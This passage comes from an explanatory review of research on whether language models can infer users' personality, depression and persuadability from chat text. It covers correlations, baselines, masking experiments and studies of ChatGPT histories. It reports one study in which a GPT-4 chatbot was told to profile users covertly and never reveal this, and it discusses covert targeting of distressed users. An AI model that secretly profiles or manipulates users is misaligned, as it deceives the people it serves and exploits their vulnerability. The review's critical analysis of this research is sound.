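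*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, a Chinese study of depressed patients, found an even larger difference. Function words made up about 19% of non-suicidal patients' answers to a question about suicide, compared with 42% for patients at low risk and 44% for those at high risk, a group of only 13. But the non-suicidal patients' percentages varied widely (the standard deviation was 22 points), which suggests that many of them gave very short answers with few or no function words. The difference may mostly arise because patients with something to report speak in fuller sentences.

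"Absolutist" words express certainty or totality, such as "always", "never", "completely" and "nothing". Efe and colleagues cite three earlier studies that linked these words to suicidality, but did not test the words on their own chats. In the trial by O'Dea and colleagues, LIWC's "all-or-nothing" category contributed somewhat to the model for anxiety, but that model explained only 3% of the variance.

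Absolutist language includes both function words and content words, so findings about it are only partly about function words. "Nothing" and "none" are pronouns, and LIWC counts "never" as a negation, so all three are function words. "Completely" and "absolutely" are adverbs, which count as content words here.

### What the correlation means for one person and for a million

In Blue's article, Mehl says that the average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400 are first-person singular pronouns, and that people prone to distress may use up to 2,000. The typical gap must be far smaller than 600 words. Among krisenchat users, the standard deviation of I-talk was about 2.5 percentage points. If everyday speech varies by a similar amount, a correlation of .15 between neuroticism and I-talk implies that someone one standard deviation above average in neuroticism says "I", "me"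 or "my" about 60 more times a day than average, an increase of roughly 4%.

Suppose a system flags the 10% of its users with the highest I-talk to find the 10% who are most depressed. If I-talk and depression were unrelated, 10 of every 100 flagged users would be among the most depressed 10%. With r = .10 and the normal model from earlier sections, about 13 would be.

This is far too inaccurate for a diagnosis. The other 87 flagged users are false alarms, and because the flagged group is the same size as the most depressed tenth, the system also misses 87 of every 100 people in that tenth. Family doctors do better, though they also make many mistakes. Tølbøll cites research in which they recognised only half of depressed patients and wrongly diagnosed 19% of the others. If the system flagged the top fifth of users for I-talk, its false alarm rate would be about the same as the doctors',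 but it would find only about 25% of the most depressed tenth.

Flagging users looks a little more useful for mass targeting. Among a million users, the flagged 100,000 would include about 13,300 from the most depressed tenth, compared with 10,000 in a random 100,000. A company that made money only from very depressed people would reach a third more of them per message, which might be worthwhile if messages were expensive.

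When messages cost almost nothing, though, a company could send the same one to everybody and reach all 100,000 of the most depressed users. A weak cue is useful mainly when approaching the wrong people would hurt the company, for example because they would complain or be put off by the message. In that case, the 86,700 false alarms become a problem for the company as well.

This assumes that the correlation is .10 in the text the system analyzes. If most of that text is impersonal, the true figure could be close to zero, and the flagged group would be little better than a random one. Raw I-talk might still pick out distressed users indirectly if they discuss personal problems with a chatbot more often than other users do. But the useful information would then be the topic, which a system could identify directly from content words.

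Comparing a user's pronouns with that user's own baseline over time might avoid some of these problems. Efe and colleagues mention research in which I-talk fell during text-based therapy. However, a sudden increase in I-talk might only mean that the user has changed the subject.

### Distress and susceptibility to persuasion

The word "vulnerable" can describe someone who is suffering or someone whose mind or behaviour is easy to influence, and these are different properties. The depression studies above measured symptoms. They did not test whether people who said "I" more were more gullible or more likely to fall for a scam.

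Distress could plausibly make people easier or harder to persuade. Stade and colleagues note that depressed people tend to seek a lot of reassurance, which might make them responsive to a chatbot that offers it. But O'Dea and colleagues describe depression as involving low motivation and difficulty foreseeing positive events, so a message that promises a better future and asks the reader to act may work poorly on someone who is depressed. The effect of distress on persuasion could therefore depend heavily on the message.

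Even if distressed people and persuadable people both say "I" more, small correlations don't show that distressed people are more persuadable. If I-talk correlates at .10 with both distress and susceptibility to persuasion, the correlation between distress and susceptibility could mathematically be anything from −.98 to 1.

*Winning Arguments* (2016) tests the link between function words and persuasion more directly, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change it. It compares posts whose authors changed their minds with posts whose authors didn't. Each of the more than 12,000 posts analyzed had attracted at least ten challengers, so that a view wouldn't look resistant just because nobody had tried to change it.

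People who changed their minds used more first-person singular pronouns, such as "I", in their posts, and those who didn't used "we" more. The proposed explanation is that "I" presents a belief as one's own, which affirms the self and makes it easier to change one's mind, while "we" spreads responsibility for the belief over a group. People who didn't change their minds also used more decisive words, including "anyone", "nothing", "certain" and "wrong".

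Writing style only weakly signaled whether a writer's view could be changed. Human judges who saw two posts and had to pick the one with the changeable view did no better than chance. A model that used stylistic features, including pronouns, beat random guessing but did not significantly beat a model that used only the post's length. The models that did beat the length model used all the words in the post. Function words may have helped those models, but they were not enough on their own.

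These results also concern individual opinions more than the people who hold them. Someone might write "I think" about a tax policy and "we all know" about religion, and be open to argument on only one of them. ChangeMyView users have volunteered to hear counterarguments, unlike most people who ask a chatbot for help, so the finding may not carry over to chat. If it does, it might help a system guess when a user is open to persuasion, but not which users are generally easy to persuade.

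Of two supposed signs of distress, frequent use of "I" was associated with changeable views, while "nothing", a typical absolutist word, was associated with resistant ones. A system that treated every linguistic sign of distress as a sign of persuadability would misread at least one of them.

The evidence on loneliness is more indirect. Stade and colleagues used an existing formula that estimates how lonely people are from their words, and found that more depressed people scored higher. They did not measure the participants' loneliness separately. The formula gives heavy weight to first-person singular pronouns, so the result may largely repeat the finding about I-talk. Even a good measure of loneliness would not show whether lonely people are easier to persuade.

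*Winning Arguments* also reports a result about the persuader's function words. Relative to their length, successful replies shared more stopwords (very common words, mostly function words) with the original post than unsuccessful ones did, and fewer content words. This suggests that presenting new ideas in a familiar style may help. However, the stopword result reversed when the researchers cut the replies to equal length, so it is not very solid. If it does hold, a chatbot could benefit by copying a user's style, without inferring anything about their personality or mood.

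## How accurately language models infer traits from chat

Language models can infer personality from text more accurately than chance, but their accuracy depends heavily on how much the text reveals about the writer. In one experiment with 566 chatbot users, a model's estimates correlated with self-reports at .44 on average when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, and at .12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

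These figures describe text in general and do not show whether the model relied on function words.

### Accuracy figures and their baselines

Some studies report correlations, and others report the percentage of people that a system classifies correctly. That percentage depends on the number of groups as well as on the quality of the system. The table below converts between the two using the normal model from earlier sections, assuming groups of equal size. The last column is for a system that picks out the 100 people in 1,000 whom it rates highest on a trait.

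| Correlation with self-report | Correct half | Correct third | How many of the 100 really are in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 33.3% | 10 |
| .12 | 53.8% | 36.6% | 14 |
| .22 | 57.1% | 39.5% | 18 |
| .29 | 59.4% | 41.7% | 21 |
| .44 | 64.5% | 46.9% | 29 |

A developer could truthfully claim an accuracy of either 64.5% or 46.9% for a system that correlates at .44. Both figures are hard to interpret without their baselines, meaning the accuracy someone could reach without reading the text.

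### Diaries, interviews and Facebook posts

Some of the best results come from text far more personal than most chat. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial language models to score the Big Five from spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another. The scoring was zero-shot, meaning the models received no training examples for the task.

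The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. They also compared well with machine-learning models built for the task, and they predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, but a score that predicts behaviour must contain some real information about the person.

Results differed between the seven models, and the average of all their scores agreed with self-reports best. Averaging helps because the models' errors partly cancel out. If k models each correlate at r with the self-report and at m with one another, their average correlates with the self-report at

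r / √((1 + (k − 1)m) / k).

Suppose seven models' estimates of a trait each correlate with it at .30. Their average would correlate with the trait at .37 if the estimates correlated with one another at .60, but at only .31 if they correlated at .90. A company with stored chat logs could average several models' estimates, but a chatbot profiling a user mid-conversation would normally have only its own.

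Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) were much less impressed in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, although the interviews they used should also have been revealing. In these 555 semi-structured interviews, people reflected on recent emotional and social experiences. Each person completed the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire, in the same session. Three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, one of Meta's LLaMA models and DeepSeek) then predicted people's answers to the ten items or their trait scores. For the trait scores, they also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. They concluded that the models' ability to infer validated traits from natural language is still limited, and urged caution about psychological and clinical uses.

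The short questionnaire may account for some of this. The BFI-10 has two items per trait, compared with twelve on the full BFI-2, so each score contains more random error. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable a questionnaire remains when it keeps only a fraction s of its items:

α_short = sα / (1 + (s − 1)α).

If a twelve-item scale has a reliability of .86, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about .51 for a two-item version. A model whose estimates correlate at .30 with the long scale would then correlate at only about .23 with the short one, even though its estimates hadn't changed. The actual drop is probably smaller, because people who design short questionnaires choose the items carefully. Still, correlations from studies that use different questionnaires aren't directly comparable.

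Accuracy on job interviews appears to fall in the same general range. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a validation study of conversational AI, cites earlier work on InterviewBERT, which Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke developed using more than 3 million job interview transcripts. Its predictions correlated with people's traits at .37 on average, and at .45 for openness. The traits came from HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five. InterviewBERT had the advantage of being specialised for one kind of text, in which applicants answer questions about themselves.

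Facebook posts are a slightly better guide to what a system could learn without asking, because people don't write them in answer to an interviewer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) fed people's status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in chunks, with a short prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. The ratings had an average correlation of .29 with self-reports.

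That result mattered in 2023 mainly because it took so little work. Earlier systems needed many texts from people with known personality scores and a separately trained model for each trait, while Peters and Matz needed only one paragraph of instructions. But they used Facebook posts, which are usually about the writer, unlike many questions to a chatbot.

### What changes when the chatbot asks the questions

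A chatbot can also influence how much people reveal. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 600 people in the US, of whom 566 remained in the final sample, and randomly assigned them to three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4:

- The assessor had instructions to chat naturally while rating the user's Big Five traits, and to "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them".
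- The acquaintance had instructions to get to know the user as if the two were meeting for the first time.
- The assistant had only a common default instruction, "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers asked some participants to have a natural conversation and others to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Each sent 15 messages and then filled in the 60-item BFI-2. GPT-4 rated each transcript three times, and the researchers compared the average rating with the questionnaire score.

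The table shows the correlations for participants who used the chatbot however they liked.

| Trait | Assessor | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .48 | .32 | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .38 | .07 | .06 |
| Extraversion | .50 | .11 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .18 | .18 |
| Neuroticism | .64 | .27 | .19 |
| Average | .45 | .19 | .11 |

Participants instructed to converse naturally produced similar averages of .44, .25 and .13. Accuracy depended much more on the chatbot's instructions than on the users'. Across both groups of users, the average correlation was .44 with the assessor, .22 with the acquaintance and .12 with the assistant. The variance explained was therefore about 20% with the assessor and a little over 1% with the assistant.

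GPT-4's average of .12 is no better than simple word counts can achieve. In the pooled data from Koutsoumpis and colleagues, function words alone reached about .11, and all the LIWC categories together reached about .23. The similarity between .12 and .11 is a coincidence and doesn't suggest that GPT-4 relied on function words. The low average does show that reading whole sentences helps little when they contain almost nothing about the person. GPT-4 also had only 15 messages per user, while some of the word-count studies had years of blog posts.

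The estimates for single traits are rough because each combination of chatbot and user instructions had only about 90 participants. For neuroticism with the assistant, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.02 to .39. Four of the ten assistant correlations were significant in the one-sided tests that Peters and colleagues used, but only one of the ordinary two-sided intervals excludes zero. Nine of the ten correlations were positive, so the assistant conversations probably contained some information about personality, but there isn't enough data to know which traits they revealed best.

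The hidden assessment did not clearly make the conversation worse for users. Overall, they found chats with the assessor and the acquaintance similarly natural, pleasant and engaging. Both were rated higher than the assistant, which scored well only for the quality of its answers. Among people who had a natural conversation, pleasantness averaged 5.9 out of 7 with the assessor and 5.6 with the assistant. A company could therefore get accurate profiles by adding a hidden instruction to its chatbot, and users might well enjoy the conversation.

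Peters and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as a lower bound because they used simple prompts and short conversations. They also suggest that people with a genuine need might reveal more to an assistant than study participants do. The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models are much more capable.

A better model would probably help less than these points suggest. The same version of GPT-4 reached .44 in one condition and .12 in another, so most of the gap must come from what the users wrote rather than the model's ability to interpret it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and a formula to add up a column, even a perfect model could infer very little about their agreeableness. More chat history is a more promising way to improve accuracy, because most people eventually ask about something personal.

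### Real ChatGPT histories

*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used the ChatGPT logs of 668 people, which contained 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. These logs are the closest match to ordinary use in this research because people wrote the chats for their own purposes. The participants lived in the US and the UK and took a standard personality test, according to the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026).

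The researchers grouped the chats by topic and trained models to place each user in one of three groups on each trait. The models did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies not in all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

That 44% is a relative improvement, not a gain of 44 percentage points. With three equal groups, the baseline is 33.3%, so the accuracy would be 1.44 × 33.3%, or 48%. Unequal groups would raise both the baseline and the accuracy, but the highest accuracy Desmarais reports for the study is 61%. The accuracy for extraversion in these chats should therefore be between 48% and 61%.

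Under the normal model, placing 48% of people in the correct third requires a correlation of about .47. The assessor chatbot in the previous experiment reached .50 for extraversion among people who used it freely. If the groups in Cögendez and colleagues' data were roughly equal in size, people who discuss their relationships with ChatGPT reveal about as much about their extraversion as people whom a chatbot secretly interviews. The topic already brings out the relevant information, so no hidden instruction is needed to elicit it.

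#### Why "61% accuracy" is misleading

The Euronews article gives the accuracy as "up to 61 %" and mentions neither the three groups nor a baseline. With three groups, the right baseline depends on how many people are in each group. Many readers will wrongly compare 61% with the 50% of a coin flip and conclude that the system is slightly better than guessing. The table compares three ways of dividing people whose scores follow a bell curve.

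| Who counts as "medium" | Accuracy of always guessing the largest group | 61% compared with that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The middle third | 33% | 83% better |
| Everyone within half a standard deviation of average | 38% | 59% better |
| Everyone within one standard deviation of average | 68% | 11% worse |

Depending on the sizes of the groups, 61% accuracy could be impressive or worse than always guessing the largest group. With three equal groups, it would require a correlation of about .74, which is higher than GPT-4 achieved for any trait, even when it steered the conversation. Unequal groups are a more plausible explanation, possibly combined with some luck.

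The baseline also affects which traits seem easiest to infer. According to Desmarais, the system was particularly good at predicting agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) but did poorly on conscientiousness. Cögendez and colleagues, however, chose extraversion as the example in their summary. A trait can have the highest raw accuracy because most people fall into the same group on it. The system may then have learned little beyond guessing that group.

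Because the researchers tested many combinations of trait and topic, the best result may partly reflect luck. If they tested each model on a fifth of the participants (about 134 people) and the three groups were equal in size, a model that guessed at random would typically score within about 4 percentage points of 33%. The best of 20 such models would be expected to reach about 41%. An accuracy of 48% would still stand out, but the same system would probably score lower on new users.

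#### What a small classifier shows about chatbots

This study used versions of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 that is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots and can't hold a conversation. The researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples from people whose personality scores they knew.

The results are hard to transfer to a chatbot because it differs from the study's model in two ways that work in opposite directions. A current chatbot would interpret the chats far better than RoBERTa-base does. But a chatbot that infers traits zero-shot isn't trained on its users' questionnaire scores, so it can't learn from them that, for example, asking for help with travel plans goes with openness in this population. The study shows that the logs contain information about personality, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT extracts it.

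A company could combine both advantages by fine-tuning a large model on its own users' chats. It would need personality scores for only some of those users, and 668 people were enough in this study. The resulting model would probably be more accurate than RoBERTa-base or a zero-shot chatbot.

Desmarais reports that the system worked best with longer chat histories. This is more consistent with inference from content words than from function words. Extra text soon stops improving the estimate of how often someone uses function words, but new conversations keep adding facts, such as an argument with a brother or a plan to change careers, and each may reveal something different about the person.

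Karnam et al. (2026) studied about 825,000 ChatGPT interactions donated by 300 users and found that, over time, users turned to it more for mental health and disclosed more personal information. A user's early chats may therefore be a poor guide to how much later ones will reveal.

Both datasets come from people who agreed to share their chat histories. People with the most sensitive chats may have declined, so typical users might be somewhat easier to profile than these volunteers. According to the Euronews article, Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any one person quite small and see the main danger in large-scale use, such as manipulation campaigns that spread disinformation or political propaganda.

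### Inferring distress from chat

When GPT-4 could ask questions, it inferred neuroticism, the Big Five trait most closely related to distress, better than any other trait. The assessor's estimates correlated with self-reported neuroticism at .64 among people who used the chatbot freely and at .46 among those who had a natural conversation. With the assistant, the correlations were only .19 and .13, respectively.

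Suppose a system flagged the 10% of users whom GPT-4 rated as most neurotic. Of every 100 users flagged, 14 to 17 would be in the true top 10% if they had chatted with the assistant, and 30 to 42 if they had chatted with the assessor. Flagging people at random would give 10, and the I-talk flag for depression in the previous section gave about 13. So in ordinary assistant chat, a model that reads the whole conversation may be barely better than a program that counts "I". A chatbot that gets people to talk about themselves could do three or four times as well as chance, but most of the people it flagged would still not be in the top 10%.

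In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to infer people's Big Five traits from conversations. The models' performance differed between people with and without depressive symptoms. An accuracy figure for the general public may therefore be wrong for distressed users, for whom a mistake could do the most harm.

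Users also disclose health problems directly, for example by mentioning that their therapist has changed their medication. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines health privacy in the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The accompanying survey recorded only age, gender and country of residence, so researchers can use it to check a model's guess about someone's age but not about their mental health.

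In mental health studies based on chat logs, if the only evidence that someone is depressed comes from the chat itself, a model can score well by recognising people who say they are depressed. To show that it can identify people who haven't mentioned their depression, researchers need a separate measure, such as a symptom questionnaire. Ideally, they would also run a test that excludes chats in which users name the condition.

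### Do models rate people too favourably?

A correlation shows whether a model ranks people correctly, but not whether its scores are too high or too low. If a model rated everyone one point too low, the correlation with self-reports would stay the same.

In research on written texts, ChatGPT has sometimes rated people too favourably on every trait. One might expect this of systems trained to be polite. Language models' descriptions of themselves are flattering too. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes a comparison of seven language models with 70 people. The models came across as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the humans. If a model's default is such a personality, it might well attribute the same traits to its users.

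In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 gave people lower scores than they gave themselves on all five traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap was 0.4 points for openness, 0.8 for agreeableness, 1.0 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. Only the lower neuroticism scores are clearly flattering. Someone who gave themselves an average score of 3 for conscientiousness would typically have received about a 2 from GPT-4, which most people would find insulting.

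These averages combine all three chatbots, including the assistant, whose conversations often revealed little about the user. GPT-4 had to score every trait even if the user had only asked about recipes, and it may have given a low score when the conversation showed no sign of the trait. That would explain why neuroticism had the largest gap, since few people reveal their anxieties to a stranger in 15 messages. If this is right, the low scores mostly reflect missing evidence and might disappear in longer or more personal conversations.

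Average error in the scores matters less for tailoring when a system uses them only to rank people than when it takes them at face value. An advertiser who sends a message to the most anxious tenth of users needs only the ranking. A chatbot that offers extra reassurance to anyone who scores above 3 on neuroticism would miss many anxious users, because someone with a true score of 4 would receive about 2.4 on average. The operator could correct the average error by giving a few hundred users a questionnaire, but this correction is missing when a chatbot infers a profile ad hoc during a conversation.

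### Accuracy in different demographic groups

Peters and colleagues found little evidence that GPT-4's accuracy differs between demographic groups. They split the sample in two by gender, age, race, education and income, and compared the correlations for each trait, making 25 comparisons. Two differences were significant at the 5% level, both for income. For conscientiousness, the correlation was .24 among people who earned less than $50,000 and .06 among those who earned more. For agreeableness, the correlations were .32 and .14. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 25 comparisons, so two are weak evidence that accuracy varies with income.

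The comparisons could also have missed real differences. With about 280 people in each half, a gap between correlations of .20 and .30 would usually not reach significance. The sample was entirely American, and the racial comparison put everyone who wasn't White into one group. The researchers call the findings preliminary.

Differences in how far GPT-4 underestimated people are harder to attribute to chance, since seven of 25 comparisons were significant. It underestimated conscientiousness by 1.2 points among older participants and 0.9 among younger ones. The gap for neuroticism was larger among younger participants, at 1.7 points compared with 1.4 among older ones.

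A simple explanation for these age differences is that GPT-4 gave most people similar scores. Older people tend to describe themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic than younger people do. If a model gives everyone roughly the same low score, the gap between that score and the self-reports will be larger for the group that rates itself higher. The model would then be treating both groups alike and missing a real difference between them.

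That explanation doesn't fit the gender results. Women usually report higher neuroticism than men, so the gap should have been larger for women, but GPT-4 underestimated their neuroticism by 1.4 points and men's by 1.7. The women may have talked about their worries more openly. GPT-4 may also have inferred users' gender from the conversation and applied a stereotype, in which case part of what looks like personality inference would be a guess based on gender. Comparing its ratings of conversations that differ only in the user's stated gender would help separate the two explanations.

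## Whether models rely on function words or on content

Nobody has yet shown how far language models rely on function words when they infer a trait. In the closest experiment, researchers hid most of the topical words in people's essays, and a model's personality labels became somewhat less accurate on average but stayed better than chance. The masked essays still contained emotional words, though, so function words may explain little of the remaining accuracy.

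Whether models infer traits from function words or from content affects how much control people have over what they reveal. If models rely mostly on content, someone who wants to hide their anxiety from a chatbot can protect themselves to some extent by not mentioning their therapist or their sleepless nights. But people can hardly write without pronouns, articles and negations, so if models make good use of function words, users would need a tool that rewrites their messages before they send them.

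### The masking experiment

Researchers usually can't look inside a commercial model, so they change its input and see how the output changes. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, did this by masking, which means hiding some of the words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads a text and labels its author "high" or "low" on each of the Big Five traits, without any training examples.
2. A program replaces topical and demographic words, including all numbers, with underscores. Several hidden words in a row become a single underscore.
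3. The model labels the masked text in the same way.
4. The researchers compare both sets of labels with the authors' questionnaire results.

One student complained in an essay, "When I'm put into these stupid situations it just makes life that much harder". After masking, this became "When I'm ___ into these stupid ___ it just ___ much harder".

The largest test used 2,468 essays in which students wrote down whatever came to mind. The essays averaged 672 words, of which 471 remained after masking. The table shows how GPT-5.4-mini's labels correlated with the questionnaire labels.

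| Trait | Full essay | Masked essay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | −.010 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | −.099 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | −.040 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | −.001 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | −.032 |

Only the drop for conscientiousness is clearly larger than chance would produce. With this many essays, the standard error is about .02 for each correlation and at most about .03 for the difference between two correlations. The same pattern appeared when Harbison and Goel tried five models with two prompts each on a sample of 226 essays. Of the ten correlations for each trait, the number that were significant fell from 10 to 9 for openness and from 8 to 7 for agreeableness, but from 4 to 1 for conscientiousness.

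All of these correlations are small. For conscientiousness, GPT-5.4-mini put about 61% of the authors in the correct half before masking and 56% after. For neuroticism it managed only 52% with the full essay, which is worse than a correlation of .115 would suggest. The reason is that the model gave nearly everyone the same label. When half the authors are truly high on a trait and the model labels a share q of them high, accuracy is

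1/2 + r√(q(1 − q)).

With a correlation of .115, the model's accuracy would be almost 56% if it split the authors evenly between the two neuroticism labels. An accuracy of 52% implies that it gave about 96% of them the same label.

Harbison and Goel also tested 226 posts, averaging 89 words, in which graduate students introduced themselves on a course forum. Extraversion was the only trait the models detected with any regularity. It correlated significantly with the models' labels in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt, and masking reduced that to two. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation fell from .226 to .062. The course had asked the students about their hobbies, and people who write about team sports and evenings with friends reveal a lot about their extraversion through nouns and verbs. With the simpler of the two prompts, however, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation only fell from .162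 to .153.

Single Facebook posts, of about 17 words each, gave the models very little information. Of 50 correlations based on the full posts, four were significant, while chance alone would produce two or three. None of GPT-4o's significant correlations remained significant after masking, but this means little because there were so few to begin with.

### Why this doesn't isolate function words

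The main problem is that the masking program kept far more than function words. It also kept words for emotions (such as joy, anger and shame), swear words, words about thinking and confusion, and any word that a standard emotion dictionary marks as positive or negative. In the student's complaint above, the program kept "stupid", which is probably better evidence of the writer's mood than "when" or "into".

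In the pooled word-count research, agreeableness correlated most strongly with anger words, and it also correlated with swearing. *Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) analysed the same collection of essays and found that "fucking" and "stupid" were the words most typical of less agreeable writers. The masking rules keep words like these, so a model could label agreeableness as well after masking as before it, without using pronouns at all.

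Openness is a better candidate for a function-word effect. It was the only trait that correlated more strongly with a function-word category (articles) than with emotion or social words, and its correlation barely changed under masking. Neuroticism is linked to I-talk, so it should be the other candidate, but the model gives 96% of people the same neuroticism label, so we can't learn much about what it relies on.

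A rough calculation also suggests that function words can't explain all of the signal that survived masking. The average correlation across the five traits was .168 for the full essays and .132 for the masked ones. Both figures are based on "high" and "low" labels, which lowers the correlation. Under the normal model from earlier sections, .132 corresponds to about .21 between continuous scores, while counts of function words reached only about .11 in the pooled research. Either GPT-5.4-mini gets much more out of function words than counting does, or much of the remaining signal came from the emotional and cognitive words. The second explanation seems more likely because the masking left in so many of those words.

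Masking content words tests whether the remaining words are enough for a label, but not whether the model used them when it had the full text. A model that can label a text from function words alone may still rely on content words when both are available. To find out what a model depends on, researchers would also need to mask only the function words and measure how much accuracy drops.

The masked essays were 30% shorter, so some of the loss for conscientiousness could come from having less text. A control that masked random words would test this, but it is also missing. Saeteros and colleagues ran such a control on posts from a forum about the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Members often mention their own type, so the researchers masked the type names, about 1.6% of all words. They found that the model had relied mostly on members' statements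 of their own type. The chance that it ranked a random introvert as more introverted than a random extravert fell from 74% to 60% when they masked the type names, but only to 73% when they masked the same number of words at random.

The essays do provide a partial control, because removing the same words clearly worsened the results for only one of the five traits, conscientiousness. This suggests that the particular words mattered. Saeteros and colleagues trained smaller language models on the essays and calculated how much each word pushed a model towards its answer. The influential words included "work", "homework" and "assignment" for conscientiousness, "sorority" and "football" for extraversion, and "hate" and "hurt" for neuroticism.

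These are nearly all content words, but rankings like this may underrate function words. A single use of "sorority" can be very informative, while "the" is informative only through a pattern across hundreds of uses, which might not put it near the top of a list. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which tests style by masking content words during training, also warns that such word scores are not guaranteed to match what the model does.

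### What a test with function words alone would look like

No published study appears to have tested whether a current language model can infer personality from function words alone. Such a test would be easy to set up, and the table shows how it would treat the sentence "I hate my job, and I'm afraid the new manager thinks I can't handle it."

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Masking similar to LEX-EC | I hate my ___, and I'm afraid the ___ thinks I can't ___ it |
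| Function words in order | I ___ my ___, and I'm ___ the ___ I can't ___ it |
| Function words in alphabetical order | and, can't, I, I, I'm, it, my, the |
| Content words only | ___ hate ___ job ___ afraid ___ new manager thinks ___ handle ___ |

The exact result in the first row would depend on the word lists. Anyone who reads the first version can tell that the writer is worried. The second version contains no emotional words, so a model that still labelled people correctly from texts like this would have to be using the function words and their positions.

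Even when the content words are removed, a model might use the function words to guess the topic. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and replaced the content words with the word BLANK, keeping word endings and punctuation. They asked GPT-5.1 to reconstruct the originals. The reconstructions averaged .59 on a measure of similarity in meaning, as good as when made-up words replaced the content words. In the made-up-word version, an unrelated passage of the same genre scored .43.

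In one example, the model recovered the subject and argument of a passage about federal law overriding state law, but wrote about cigarette warnings where the original had labels on medical devices. Results varied a lot, and some passages were unrecoverable. Podcast transcripts were harder than fiction, so chat may be harder too. Only models that reason before answering did the task well.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives an example closer to chat. The researchers took a new Reddit post by someone who had eaten some Dutch breakfast bacon and wanted to know if it was safe raw. They replaced most of the content words with nonsense and gave the result to OpenAI's o3. The model got many details wrong, but it correctly inferred that someone was asking whether a food from a grocery store was safe to eat. When the researchers restored the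 word "Netherlands", the model's main remaining error was identifying the meat as beef instead of pork.

A capable model can sometimes infer a message's topic even when the content words are hidden, so a function-word test that keeps the words in order could overstate how much style reveals. Collapsing several blanks into one, as Harbison and Goel did, removes some of the clues. Putting the function words in alphabetical order removes most of them, but it also removes information about style. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of methods for identifying authors, reports that recording which function words follow one another reduced errors by 29% on average compared with counting them. Running the test with the words in their original order and again in alphabetical order would give a high and a low estimate of how much style reveals.

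### Recognising an author is a different task

The best evidence that language models can learn from function words alone comes from novels. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* uses small versions of GPT-2, each trained on the books of one of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. With function words alone, the models learned patterns specific to the author for five of the eight, compared with six for content words alone and three for parts of speech alone. The difference between function words and content words was not statistically significant.

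In other authorship research, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) found in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* that the average noun carries more information about who wrote a text than the average function word. *Authorship identification under domain shift* found that function words were among the most useful features across blogs, tweets and Reddit comments, but were still "far from sufficient" for matching an author's writing in one of these to their writing in another.

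Even a perfect score at recognising authors would be little evidence that a model can infer personality, because a habit can identify Austen without being common among people who share her traits. The bloggers Yarkoni studied used words at rates steady enough to help identify them, but neuroticism accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in how often they used "I" (the square of the .12 correlation).

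The training also differs. Each GPT-2 model was trained on several books by the author it had to recognise. A chatbot talking to a new user has no earlier writing from that person labelled "neurotic", so it has to rely on what it has learned about people in general.

A model's general knowledge of how people write can mislead it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of how six current models judged texts that go against the usual association between formal writing and older authors. The models misjudged the author's age. Style may well have influenced their answers, but it led them to a stereotype that was wrong for these texts.

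### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

A language model produces its explanation for a label the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model arrived at the label.

Harbison and Goel checked whether GPT-4o-mini relied on language or content when judging extraversion in the student introductions. They asked the model to justify each label, and one person sorted the 226 explanations by the kind of evidence cited. With an ordinary prompt, 50% of the explanations cited only language or something close to it, such as tone, and the rest mentioned topics or demographic details. When the researchers told the model to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns, the share of linguistic explanations rose to 68%, but 32% still mentioned topics or demographics.

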